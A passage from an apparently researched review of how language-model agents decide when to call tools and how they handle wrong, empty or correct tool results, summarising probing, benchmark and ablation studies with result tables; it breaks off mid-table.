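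As a language model reads a question, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can test what information a hidden state contains by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a weighted sum of these numbers. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it.

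It was easy to predict when the model would call a tool, on both arithmetic and TruthfulQA. Predicting whether it needed one worked fairly well on arithmetic but was harder on TruthfulQA, probably because the wording of a factual question gives few clues to its difficulty.

Cheng and colleagues then checked, for each question, whether the need probe was right about the model needing the tool and whether the model's behaviour agreed with the probe. Most mismatches arose at the second stage. For example, the hidden state correctly indicated that the model needed no tool, but the model called one anyway. This happened even when the probe was highly confident. Cheng and colleagues call this disagreement between hidden state and behaviour a knowing-doing gap.

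Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with larger models. They labelled 900 tasks by whether the model failed without a tool, then trained probes on them. Given one new task that needed a tool and one that did not, the probes ranked the two correctly 89% to 96% of the time.

When Sun and colleagues asked two Llama models to first reason about whether they needed a tool, the models wrote that they would call one but almost never produced a valid call. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

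#### How much the probes show

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Cheng and colleagues had direct evidence that the call signal affects the model's decisions. Shifting the hidden states of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B along the direction that predicts a call reversed at least 94% of the mistaken decisions on arithmetic. They had no equivalent test for the need signal and describe their finding about it as only correlational.

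The two-stage count also depends on how accurate the probe is. If the probe perfectly predicted whether a tool was needed, every mismatch would fall into the second stage by definition. The count therefore shows that an outside classifier could make better decisions from the hidden state than the model does, but not that the model reached the right judgement and then ignored it.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the directions for needing a tool and for calling one were nearly at right angles in the last layers, just before the model writes its first word. They found the same in Llama 3.1 70B. The result fits the weak link between need and calls, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles.

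The probes may partly detect how hard a question looks. Sun and colleagues' hard tasks contain huge numbers and invented names, which are easy to recognise. They compared their need probe with a difficulty probe, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and used each to steer the model's tool calls. At about 0.46 calls per task, accuracy was 84.8% with the need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. Knowing what a particular model can do therefore added only a little, and they do not claim that their probe is independent of such surface clues. On six sets of ordinary factual questions, probes trained on the same kind of question ranked pairs correctly only 64% to 84% of the time.

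#### Misjudgement or failure to act

Models can misjudge whether they need a tool even though the probes found information about that need in their hidden states. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the answers were poor. Llama 3.1 8B answered no for every TruthfulQA question, though it had failed at least once on 28% of them. On arithmetic, the correlation between the models' answers and their actual need ranged from 0.07 to 0.23, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

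The models usually acted on the answers they gave. On arithmetic, three of the four acted against their own answers in less than 6% of cases. The main problem in this test was poor judgement rather than a failure to act on it.

The probe results suggest that models misjudge their need for tools because they make poor use of information they already have, both when they state whether they need a tool and when they decide whether to call one. It may be easier to make a model use this information than to teach it where its knowledge ends.

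However, the probes predict only whether a model will fail alone, and the case for calling a tool also depends on whether the tool will lead the model to the right answer. A model that correctly estimated its own ability could still make harmful calls if it overestimated how much the tool would help.

### Requests that fit a tool's inputs

A model may also call a tool because the request happens to supply the inputs the tool asks for, without first judging its own knowledge or the tool. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to do this even when the tool does something else, which they call structural alignment bias. In their example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store. The request supplies the game title and region that the only available tool asks for, but the tool can't answer the question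 because it checks sales of Nintendo Switch games.

Liu and colleagues built 5,050 such mismatched pairs and tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With randomly paired tools, the models began a call at most 0.16% of the time. When the request supplied the tool's inputs, they did so 10.5% to 41.9% of the time. When the tool had four more inputs, which the request also supplied, the rate reached 90.4% in one model.

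To test whether the fit itself caused the calls, they replaced one of the tool's inputs with one that the request did not mention. For example, they swapped the region for an option to include downloadable content. The tool was just as relevant as before, but the call rate fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for Watt-Tool-8B, a model trained specifically to use tools.

Similar wording in the request and the tool's description does not explain the effect. In another test, details from the request were moved into the tool's description, which left fewer inputs for the model to fill in. This made the description more like the request, yet the models called the tool less often.

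Liu and colleagues also have causal evidence from inside the models, which is missing for the need signal. They identified one set of connections that compares the tool's purpose with the request and another that matches the request's details to the tool's inputs. Strengthening the first set made the models call tools less often, and strengthening the second made them call tools more often. The two sets compete, and a model tends to make a wrong call when the second is stronger.

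In all of these pairs, the tool could not do what the user asked, so the wrong calls were irrelevant rather than redundant. The same bias could also contribute to redundant calls, because a question such as 30 × 40 / 2 supplies the one input a calculator needs even when the model can work out the answer alone. Liu and colleagues did not test such questions.

The bias persists in larger models. With one added input, Qwen3-32B began a wrong call 62% of the time, slightly more often than the 4B version. In a smaller sample, letting the model reason first cut the rate from 47% to 31% for Qwen3-8B and from 51% to 29% for Qwen3-14B.

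## What happens when a tool's answer is wrong, empty or already known?

After calling a tool, an agent can still reject a wrong answer, answer from memory if the tool returned nothing, or use a correct answer without dropping its own reasoning. How well it does these things depends partly on how it receives the tool's results.

### How a result competes with memory

In a simple agent loop, the text that the model reads grows with every step. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* gives its contents at step n as

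[instructions, question, a₁, t₁, ..., aₙ₋₁, tₙ₋₁]

where each a is something the model wrote and each t is a tool's output. The model computes its next word from this text and its weights together. No separate step checks the output against what the model knows.

The model can copy the tool's answer from the text, but its own answer exists only in its weights unless it wrote that answer down before the call. This puts parametric knowledge at a disadvantage.

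*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Without a tool, a model correctly answered that Harry Morgan played Colonel Potter in the television series MASH. When the same question came with the output of a lookup tool that named McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, the model answered McLean Stevenson.

A model that repeats a tool's wrong result may still hold the right answer internally. Varlamov and colleagues probed four model families and found that in two of them, models repeating a wrong result had the right answer ranked near the top in their hidden states. Getting the model to use that answer is harder. In a small test on an earlier version of their benchmark, they altered hidden states to weaken the tool's influence. The strongest edits at the end of the prompt cut copying by up to 35 percentage points, but the models then mostly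 gave neither the tool's answer nor their own.

### When the tool's answer is wrong

The full *MemToC* benchmark has 542 factual questions, mostly about people and dates. Each model first gives its best guess without a tool. It then sees the question again with a tool output that is right, wrong, an error message or missing. The prompt says that the model has already called the tool and should use the output "together with your judgment". The test therefore measures only what a model does with a result. Four small models trained to follow instructions gave these results:

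| Model | Kept its own right answer against a wrong result | Followed a right result | Repeated a wrong result when its own answer was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |

The first column shows retention, the share of its right answers that a model kept when the tool was wrong. The models gave up at least 83% of their right answers, far more than chance variation could explain. Their ranking means little, because small changes in the wording of the instructions moved each model's retention by 7 to 15 points.

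Trusting the tool was a reasonable policy for these models. With the main wording of the prompt, Llama answered only 162 of the 542 questions correctly without the tool, so a tool that was right half the time would have been more accurate than its memory. An ideal reasoner would usually follow the tool, but would make exceptions when it was sure of its own answer or the result looked wrong. The models made few such exceptions, repeating right results only 6 to 15 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

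When the four models' own answer was wrong, they were less likely to repeat a tool result from the wrong century or country than a wrong result close to the truth. But a more implausible result did not make them more likely to keep their own answer when it was right.

Users would have had no warning of these errors. Two annotators read 120 answers that models gave after a wrong tool result and found none that mentioned a conflict with the model's own knowledge. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did only slightly better, keeping 21% of its right answers.

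#### An agent that repeats a classifier

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) tested deference to a tool in an agent that made its own tool calls. The agent had to sort research papers into 40 subjects from the title and the start of the abstract. The tool was a graph neural network, a model that also learns from links between items, here the citations between papers. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B in a ReAct-style loop and could make up to six calls per paper.

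The agent could request the network's predicted subject with a confidence level, a score indicating when that prediction was likely to be wrong, and the probability of a link to another paper. The prompt required the agent to gather evidence with tools before answering, so the experiment does not show whether it would have called the network without that instruction.

Wang and Vemuri grouped the papers by how many of their neighbours in the citation network shared their subject. They tested 250 papers in each group.

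| Neighbours with the same subject | Agent without tools | Network alone | Agent with the network | Agent's answer matched the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 97.6% |
| 30% to 70% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 97.6% |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 71% | 99.2% |

The study gives no separate score for the papers that the network misclassified, but the totals show that the agent repeated almost all of the network's mistakes. The network misclassified about 390 of the 750 papers, and the agent disagreed with it on only 14. Even if the network was wrong on all 14, the agent repeated at least 96% of its mistakes. In 83% of cases, the agent made a single call and never requested the warning score.

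Deferring to the network still raised the agent's average score, from 26% without tools to 48%. Wang and Vemuri also calculated that picking the best answer for each paper from this agent, one with a different tool and one without tools would score 66%. Deferring can therefore have lost the agent at most about 18 correct answers per 100 papers, and it gained many more. So an agent can copy nearly every mistake its tool makes and still score well above its base model, provided the tool is much better at the task than the model.

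#### Do larger models defer more?

Wang and Vemuri repeated the test with other sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could barely call the tool. Agreement with the network averaged 60% for the 1.5B model, 97% for the 3B model and 98% for the 7B model, so the finding that stronger models defer more depends on the single step from 1.5B to 3B. The 1.5B model did worse by disagreeing, scoring 12 to 28 points below the network.

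The pattern also depends on the model family. In a separate test, Mistral-7B agreed with the network on 53% of papers and OLMo-2-7B, another open model, on 60%. They scored 32% and 36%, below the network's 49%, because they rejected its correct answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones.

Wang and Vemuri argue that deferring to a tool hurts larger models more because they have better alternatives. For papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, a 7B agent that could look up the neighbours' subjects scored 81%, ten points above the network. But the agent with the network did not have that lookup tool, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of a better tool than for the agent ignoring an alternative it had.

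#### Conflicts between tools and memory

The experiments so far used results that researchers had chosen or a tool with many errors. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, counted the disagreements that arise when models use tools on standard exam and mathematics questions. They define a tool-memory conflict as a question on which a model's answer from memory differs from its answer with tools. Seven models answered each question twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. Their counts convert directly into kept, gained and lost answers, here as shares of all questions:

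| Model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.7% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.3% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 84% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.1% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 39% |
| Watt 8B | 34.3% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 64% |
| Groq Llama 3 8B | 10.7% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 22% |

The first three models gained more answers than they lost, and the other four lost more than they gained. Many of the losses probably came from bad inputs or misread outputs rather than from wrong tool results, because conflicts were most common in arithmetic, where calculators are reliable. Two of the models with heavy losses, Watt and Groq's version of Llama, are small models that their developers trained specifically to call tools.

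Cheng, Pan and Amiri then showed each model its two conflicting answers and asked it to choose. By their definition, GPT-4o chose the tool's wrong answer in 41.7% of the cases where its memory was right, and its own wrong answer in 41.9% of the cases where the tool was right. That is only a little better than choosing at random, but the two kinds of error are far more balanced than in *MemToC*. One possible reason is that both answers were now in the text, so the model no longer had to rely on its weights alone for the remembered answer. These figures are only a rough guide, because the models differ between the studies and the paper also describes the figures as shares of all outputs.

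#### Misleading search results

Search engines often return a mix of right, wrong and irrelevant pages. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that reliably produce such results. On the 254 questions in their Seal-Hard set, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4% without search and 11.0% with it. The drop is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

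The breakdown by date suggests that the search results displaced knowledge the model already had. On the 149 questions whose answers last changed before 2024, R1 got 53 right without the search results and 22 with them. On the 56 questions about 2025, its correct answers rose from 0 to 3.

Most of the models that Pham and colleagues tested did at least as well with search as without it. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning effort, rose from 37.8% to 63.8%. Its result isn't directly comparable with R1's, because GPT-5 had built-in search, while R1 received Google results pasted into its prompt. The questions were also public by the time GPT-5 was tested, so it may have found the answers online. Even so, on the same kind of question, search can greatly lower one system's score and raise another's.

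### When the tool returns nothing

A model can fail to fall back on its memory even when a tool returns nothing. Falling back should be easier then than after a wrong result, because the model has no wrong answer to copy. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* includes cases of this failure. In one, an agent running on Qwen3-8B searched for an obscure historical fact. Every search failed, and the agent returned an empty answer, although the model could answer the question from memory.

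These are selected examples, and the study does not count how often this happened. It reports that direct access to tools lowered scores on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from 44.9% to 39.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 53.5% to 47.0% for Qwen3-32B. These drops are 10 and 13 questions, too few for either to be convincing alone. Some of the losses may have come from wrong tool results rather than empty ones.

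After a failed search, searching again is sometimes better than answering from memory. Another question was to name a castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed. Without tools, Qwen3-8B guessed the Tower of London. With tools, its first three searches found nothing, but the fourth identified the band as Danko Jones, from Toronto, and the fifth found the correct answer, Casa Loma. An agent therefore has to choose between searching again, answering from memory and reporting that it has no answer.

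#### Error messages

*MemToC* provides the missing counts for one kind of empty result, a message that the service is unavailable. The four small models declined to answer in 74% to 99.5% of cases when the tool returned this message. Varlamov and colleagues treat declining as the desired response because it avoids invented answers. But declining is fallback failure when the model can answer the question from memory.

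After the service message, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer questions it had got right without a tool almost as often as those it had got wrong. It declined 90% of the 378 questions it had got wrong and, judging from the overall rate, about 84% of those it had got right. It repeated its original correct answer on only 9% of the questions it had got right.

The wording of the error made a large difference. When the message said permission was denied, Llama gave its correct answer from memory on 35% of the questions it knew, up from 9%. It also declined less often on the questions it did not know, 54% of the time, down from 90%. A timeout message left its overall rate of declining unchanged at 88%, but cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 89% to 43%. Like the no-op tool's results, these messages changed the models' answers even though they contain no information about the question. An ideal reasoner would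 answer the same way after all of them.

#### Missing tools

An agent may also lack a tool it needs from the start. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) tested this with 575 tasks by removing a necessary tool from the agent's list and asking each model whether it had the right tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed the problem in 70% of cases and GPT-4o in 6%.

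Noticing did not lead to more completed tasks:

| | All tools | Necessary tool missing | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 28% | 29% |

GPT-4o did about as well with an incomplete set of tools as with none, and Claude did better with the incomplete set, so the test shows no overall loss from having the wrong tools. But many of the tasks needed outside data, such as the current weather, so there were few that the models could have answered correctly without tools. The test mainly measures whether models recognise that a tool is missing. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and may have favoured its own.

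### When the result is right

A correct tool result can leave an agent with the right answer but worse reasoning. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of x + 1/x when x is positive. A program can try thousands of values and find that the smallest result is 2. That is correct, but the search does not show that no untested value gives less. A proof takes one line. Since (x − 1)² is never negative, x² + 1 is at least 2x, and dividing by x shows that x + 1/x is at least 2.

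Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, use the term "tool-induced myopia" for cases where a model replaces reasoning with code results. To study it, they collected 1,679 competition problems for a benchmark, PyMath. A language model had judged that Python would help with each problem but not be enough to solve it. Seven models attempted 1,000 of the problems with and without their built-in Python tools.

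Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measured final accuracy separately from quality of reasoning, which they assessed only in solutions with the correct final answer. In their main test, GPT-5 compared two solutions by the same model, one written with tools and one without, and chose the solution with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra.

| Model | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Comparisons won by the solution with tools |
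|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |

Of these agents, only GPT-4.1-mini had lower final accuracy than its base model, by 13 problems in 1,000, which could be chance. Tool-induced myopia is therefore a different problem from scoring below the base model, although it could cause wrong answers on tasks that require a proof or where a program's search misses the case that matters.

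The evidence on reasoning is more mixed than the averages suggest. The judge preferred the reasoning without tools for five models, but strongly preferred Claude's reasoning with tools. All seven models left out more of the reference solutions' steps when they had tools, but the average share omitted rose only from 46.2% to 48.8%. With tools, some models also solved problems they had otherwise missed, and these may be harder to explain fully.

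The gap in reasoning generally grew with the number of tool calls. Tool calls might replace reasoning, or models may just make more calls on problems they find difficult. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read the 70 correct solutions that their measures had marked as most suspicious, and found myopia in 54% of them. If the measures work, the rate across ordinary solutions must be lower.

### When agents ignore their evidence

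Other agents make too little use of what their tools return. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific areas. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as the ions in a solution, the layout of a circuit or the structure of a molecule from its spectra.

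The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in the run records (for example, as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or revising a belief) and marked which steps drew on which. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. The agent never revised a belief in 71% of the records, and it changed its mind because evidence contradicted a hypothesis in only 26%.

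The 68% is the share of runs in which agents ignored evidence, not the share of results they ignored. A long run gives an agent many chances to leave a result unused, and some results may not matter. Agents left evidence unused most often on procedural tasks, in 82% of runs, compared with 60% on tasks where they had to discover something hidden. Yet they were most successful on the procedural tasks, where an unused result may just confirm that a step worked. Ignored evidence is more worrying on the discovery tasks, where the agent needs it to rule out wrong answers. The study included no runs without tools, so it cannot show whether ignoring evidence makes an agent score below its base model.

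The same failure occurs in mathematics. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) calls it "Tool Ignored" and detects it by having a language model check whether the code in a solution returned a correct result.

### What could decide which failure appears

The effect of a tool's result may depend largely on whether it is a finished answer. Wang and Vemuri's network returned a subject label, and the lookup tool in *MemToC* returned a name or a date. The model could copy either into its answer. With a spectrum or a chemical test result, the agent has to interpret it and connect it to a hypothesis. Long simulator outputs require similar interpretation.

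Timing could matter too. In *MemToC*, the model answers immediately after reading the tool's result, without having written down an answer beforehand. A scientific agent may have stated a hypothesis many steps earlier and keeps rereading it as part of its context, so it may favor that written hypothesis, as well as its parametric knowledge, over new evidence.

How the prompt describes the source also affects how often some models follow its answers. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same wrong answers as document search snippets instead of tool outputs, Qwen2.5-7B repeated them 35 points less often and Llama 3.1 8B 11 points less often. The other three models did not clearly change. Qwen and Llama also followed right answers less often, by 25 and 12 points, so the new description mostly reduced their reliance on the source rather than improving their ability to tell right answers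 from wrong ones.

The model is probably another factor, since Qwen deferred to the graph network much more than Mistral or OLMo did. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variation in task success to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the scaffold. These figures are about success rather than the use of evidence, and the study compared only two scaffolds, both fairly simple loops. All three models ignored evidence in similar ways.

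These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways. A direct test would give one agent the same information as a finished answer and as raw data, and vary whether the agent had already committed to its own answer.

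## On which questions do tools help, and on which do they hurt?

Whether a tool call helps or hurts an agent on a given question depends on how well the model would have done alone and on whether it can use the tool's output to improve its answer. Wu and colleagues measured both factors for seven models on six sets of questions, three with a web search tool and three with a calculator.

### Need and utility

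In their terms, a model needs a tool on a question when its score without the tool is below an acceptable level. On questions with one right answer, this means that the model gets the question wrong alone. On open-ended questions, which they score from 0 to 1, it means a score below 0.9. Utility, as defined earlier, is the change that the tool makes:

utility = score with the tool − score without it

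No score can be above 1 or below 0, so utility has a limit in each direction:

−(score without the tool) ≤ utility ≤ 1 − (score without the tool)

If a model scores 0.7 without tools, a tool can raise the score by at most 0.3 or lower it by at most 0.7. A tool therefore cannot help on questions the model already answers perfectly, and it cannot hurt on questions the model gets completely wrong.

These limits hold for any tool, even a worthless one. A tool that replaced every answer with one that is right half the time would correct half of the model's wrong answers and make half of its right ones wrong. It would "help" where the model fails and "hurt" where it succeeds, so that pattern alone is no evidence that a tool is useful. Better evidence is how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and how close the tool comes to the upper limit.

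### Three policies compared

Each model answered every question under three policies: never use the tool, always use it, and decide for itself. Under the third policy, the model first chose whether to call the tool, then wrote its final answer with any tool output available to it.

| Task | Tool | Questions | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Search | 500 | Write a paragraph about a named person, place, product or other thing taken from real chat logs |
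| InVivoQuery | Search | 500 | Answer questions that people had asked ChatGPT, such as how Walmart's retirement plan works |
| BFCL | Search | 314 | Answer short factual questions, such as which country produces Da Hong Pao tea |
| GSM-Hard | Calculator | 1,319 | Solve grade-school word problems that contain very large numbers |
| Multiplication | Calculator | 1,000 | Multiply several numbers of up to four digits |
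| Large-digit multiplication | Calculator | 1,000 | Square a number of 4 to 40 digits |

On the first two tasks, GPT-4o broke each answer into separate claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims it judged correct. The other tasks have definite answers.

When a model declined the tool, the software gave it the same plain prompt as in the no-tool control. Mistral, for example, never chose to search on the Entity task, and its score was identical to its score without search. The study therefore cannot detect the kind of answer suppression that Paturi and colleagues found.

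The scores below compare never using the tool with always using it:

| Model | Entity | InVivoQuery | BFCL | GSM-Hard | Multiplication | Large-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 → 0.76 | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.11 → 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 → 0.81 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.20 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 → 0.82 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.78 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.95 |
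| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 → 0.83 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.69 | 0.52 → 0.28 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.00 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 → 0.70 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.17 → 0.65 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.17 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.44 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.65 → 0.57 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 1.00 |

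The tool raised the score in 30 of the 42 combinations, lowered it in 10 and left it unchanged in 2. Six of the 10 drops were on one task, GSM-Hard.

### Where web search helped

Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's score on each Entity question into one of three bands (up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.9, and above 0.9) and counted how many questions changed band when the model had to search.

| Result without search | Questions | Moved up | Same band | Moved down |
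|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle band (in need) | 350 | 154 (44%) | 188 (54%) | 8 (2%) |
| High band (already answered well) | 150 | not possible | 102 (68%) | 48 (32%) |
| All | 500 | 154 (31%) | 290 (58%) | 56 (11%) |

Search improved the model's answers overall. Scores rose on 154 questions and fell on 56, whereas random variation alone would have produced about as many rises as falls.

By the original scores, search improved about 61% of the answers, twice the share that moved up a band. The bands are so wide that a paragraph could improve from 0.2 to 0.8 and still count as unchanged, so the 58% that stayed in the same band don't support Wu and colleagues' inference that search is often redundant.

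The 32% figure for good answers that got worse probably overestimates the harm, because the high band contains questions that scored well in a single run, and some of those scores were lucky. The open models ran with randomness turned off, which limits this problem, but GPT-4o may still give the same paragraph different grades. Cheng and colleagues used ten no-tool runs to judge whether a question needed tools, so luck affects their judgments less.

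Some of the harm is real, however. When asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and scored 1. The search results were all about sports teams, mainly Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. With these results in its prompt, the model wrote about the club instead and scored 0.58. The results also led it to make more specific claims about dates and stadiums, some of which were wrong.

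The scoring method makes such cases look worse. A short answer with only safe claims can get a perfect score, while a longer one with names and dates has more chances to be wrong. Wu and colleagues also had a language model rate the same answers from 1 to 5 for completeness and relevance. Of the answers that got full marks without search, 34 of 297 (11%) lost marks for completeness with search and 25 of 294 (9%) lost marks for relevance, compared with 32% for factual accuracy.

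The choice of search engine made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B scored between 0.75 and 0.78 when it always searched, whether through Google, Perplexity, Brave or Tavily.

#### Short facts and everyday questions

Search helped the open models most on BFCL, whose questions have short answers that a web page can state directly. All six gained between 25 and 48 points. They gained much less on InVivoQuery, where GPT-OSS-120B lost 8 points. Some InVivoQuery questions ask for advice or a selection, such as which of two fibre supplements to buy or which five games of a certain type are best. Search results cannot settle these as they can a factual question, such as where a tea comes from.

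GPT-5.5 fell from 0.65 to 0.57 on BFCL when it had to search. It correctly answered about 35 questions it had missed without search, but missed about 60 it had answered correctly, a larger imbalance than chance would usually produce. With search, it scored below all six open models, including the 3-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-5.5 is probably not the worst of the seven at reading search results. It ran through OpenAI's own tool-calling system rather than the software used for the others. All the models were limited to 512 tokens per answer, and the grader marked hedged answers as wrong. Any of these conditions could have affected GPT-5.5 more than the other models.

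### How far from the best possible choices?

On the Entity task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 when it never searched, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself and searched on 32% of the questions. Wu and colleagues also report an "optimal" score of 0.94, which they got by taking the better of the "never" and "always" results for each question. They note that no real agent could follow this policy, because it requires knowing both results in advance. Still, the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 appears to show how much GPT-5.5 loses by deciding poorly when to search.

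Much of this gap could be noise, because GPT-5.5 ran with randomness turned on. Suppose that search has no effect at all, and that every paragraph has an equal chance of scoring 1.0 or 0.7, with or without it. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| Without search | With search | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Average: 0.85** | **Average: 0.85** | **Average: 0.925** |

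The "optimal" score is 0.925, although no decision about when to search could raise the model's expected score above 0.85. The "optimal" score is higher because it takes the better of two results, which may be better because of luck rather than a good choice.

The optimal score can still separate gains from losses. Subtracting the "never" score from it gives the average amount that search gained per question, and subtracting the "always" score gives the average amount lost. For GPT-5.5, these are 0.09 and 0.08. If search had no effect, the two amounts would be about equal, as in the example, where both are 0.075. GPT-5.5's results are therefore close to what a search tool with no effect would produce, but search may also have helped on some questions and hurt equally on others. To find out which is true, researchers could use one pair of runs to pick the better policy for each question and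 a fresh pair to score it.

For GPT-OSS-120B, the average gain was 0.20 and the average loss was 0.05. Noise cannot easily explain this imbalance, so searching on the right questions could improve this model's score.

It also chose those questions fairly well. When it decided for itself, it searched on 30% of the questions and scored 0.72. Searching on a random 30% would have captured about 30% of the benefit of always searching and scored about 0.66. Its main mistake was searching too rarely, since always searching would have scored 0.76. On GSM-Hard, however, GPT-OSS-120B did no better than chance at choosing when to use a calculator. It called the calculator on 31% of the problems and scored 0.65, the same as it would have scored by calling it on a random 31%.

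### When a calculator reaches the limit

On the two multiplication tasks, the benefit from the tool more closely matched the need for it. With the calculator, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma and both Qwen models scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on each task. The calculator corrected nearly all of their wrong answers and changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones, so its utility was close to the upper limit. On the Entity task, GPT-OSS-120B had room to gain 0.39 but gained 0.15 with search.

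These problems suit a calculator because the models can enter the question as written and give the result as the answer. The 512-token limit may also have increased the models' need for one, since it leaves little room to work through a 40-digit multiplication in writing.

GSM-Hard problems also require the model to turn a story into a calculation before it can use the calculator well. In one problem, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, so the total is 2,287,720 + 2,287,720 / 2. If the model enters only 2,287,720 / 2 and reports the result, its answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. This kind of incomplete calculation was the most common failure when Zhang and colleagues gave agents a working calculator for ordinary grade-school problems.

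On GSM-Hard, the calculator lowered every model's score except GPT-5.5's. Four models lost between 2 and 5 points, Llama lost 16, and Mistral lost 24. Without the calculator, the models got between 28% and 82% of the problems wrong, yet it corrected at most 8 answers per 100 for any of them. A tool can therefore help little even on questions that it seems designed for and that the model often gets wrong.

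Llama 3.2 3B is the extreme case. On the multiplication task, the calculator corrected none of its wrong answers and turned 166 right answers into wrong ones. On large-digit multiplication, it got all 1,000 problems wrong both with and without the calculator. Other models got almost perfect scores with the same calculator, so Llama must have failed either to write the request correctly or to use the result. When free to choose, it still called the calculator on almost every problem in the multiplication task and on all 1,000 in the large-digit one. A tool's usefulness therefore depends on the model and the question as well as the tool, and can't be predicted from a description of the tool alone.

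#### Harder questions leave more room

The benefit of tools also grows with difficulty on Sun and colleagues' tasks. Averaged over six models, accuracy without tools was 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones, which left room for improvement of about 31, 46 and 85 points.

Telling the models not to use tools lowered accuracy by 18.1 points on easy tasks, 26.7 on medium ones and 41.4 on hard ones, compared with a neutral prompt. Tools helped even on the easy tasks because these models could not solve nearly a third of them alone. What counts as easy depends on the model, and a stronger one would have gained less from tools.

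### Tools that supply a method

*ToolLibGen* (2025) tests tools that, unlike a calculator, show a model which formula to use. GPT-5 reads worked solutions to tens of thousands of questions and turns the reusable steps into Python functions. The system then merges overlapping functions, which reduced about 175,000 mathematics functions to 8,900. When a model needs help with a question, it describes what it is looking for and receives the five closest matches. The prompt includes a warning not to trust them too much.

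The main test used new questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam. The scores below are averages over science, mathematics and medicine:

| Model | Chain of thought | Python interpreter only | Separate functions | Merged library |
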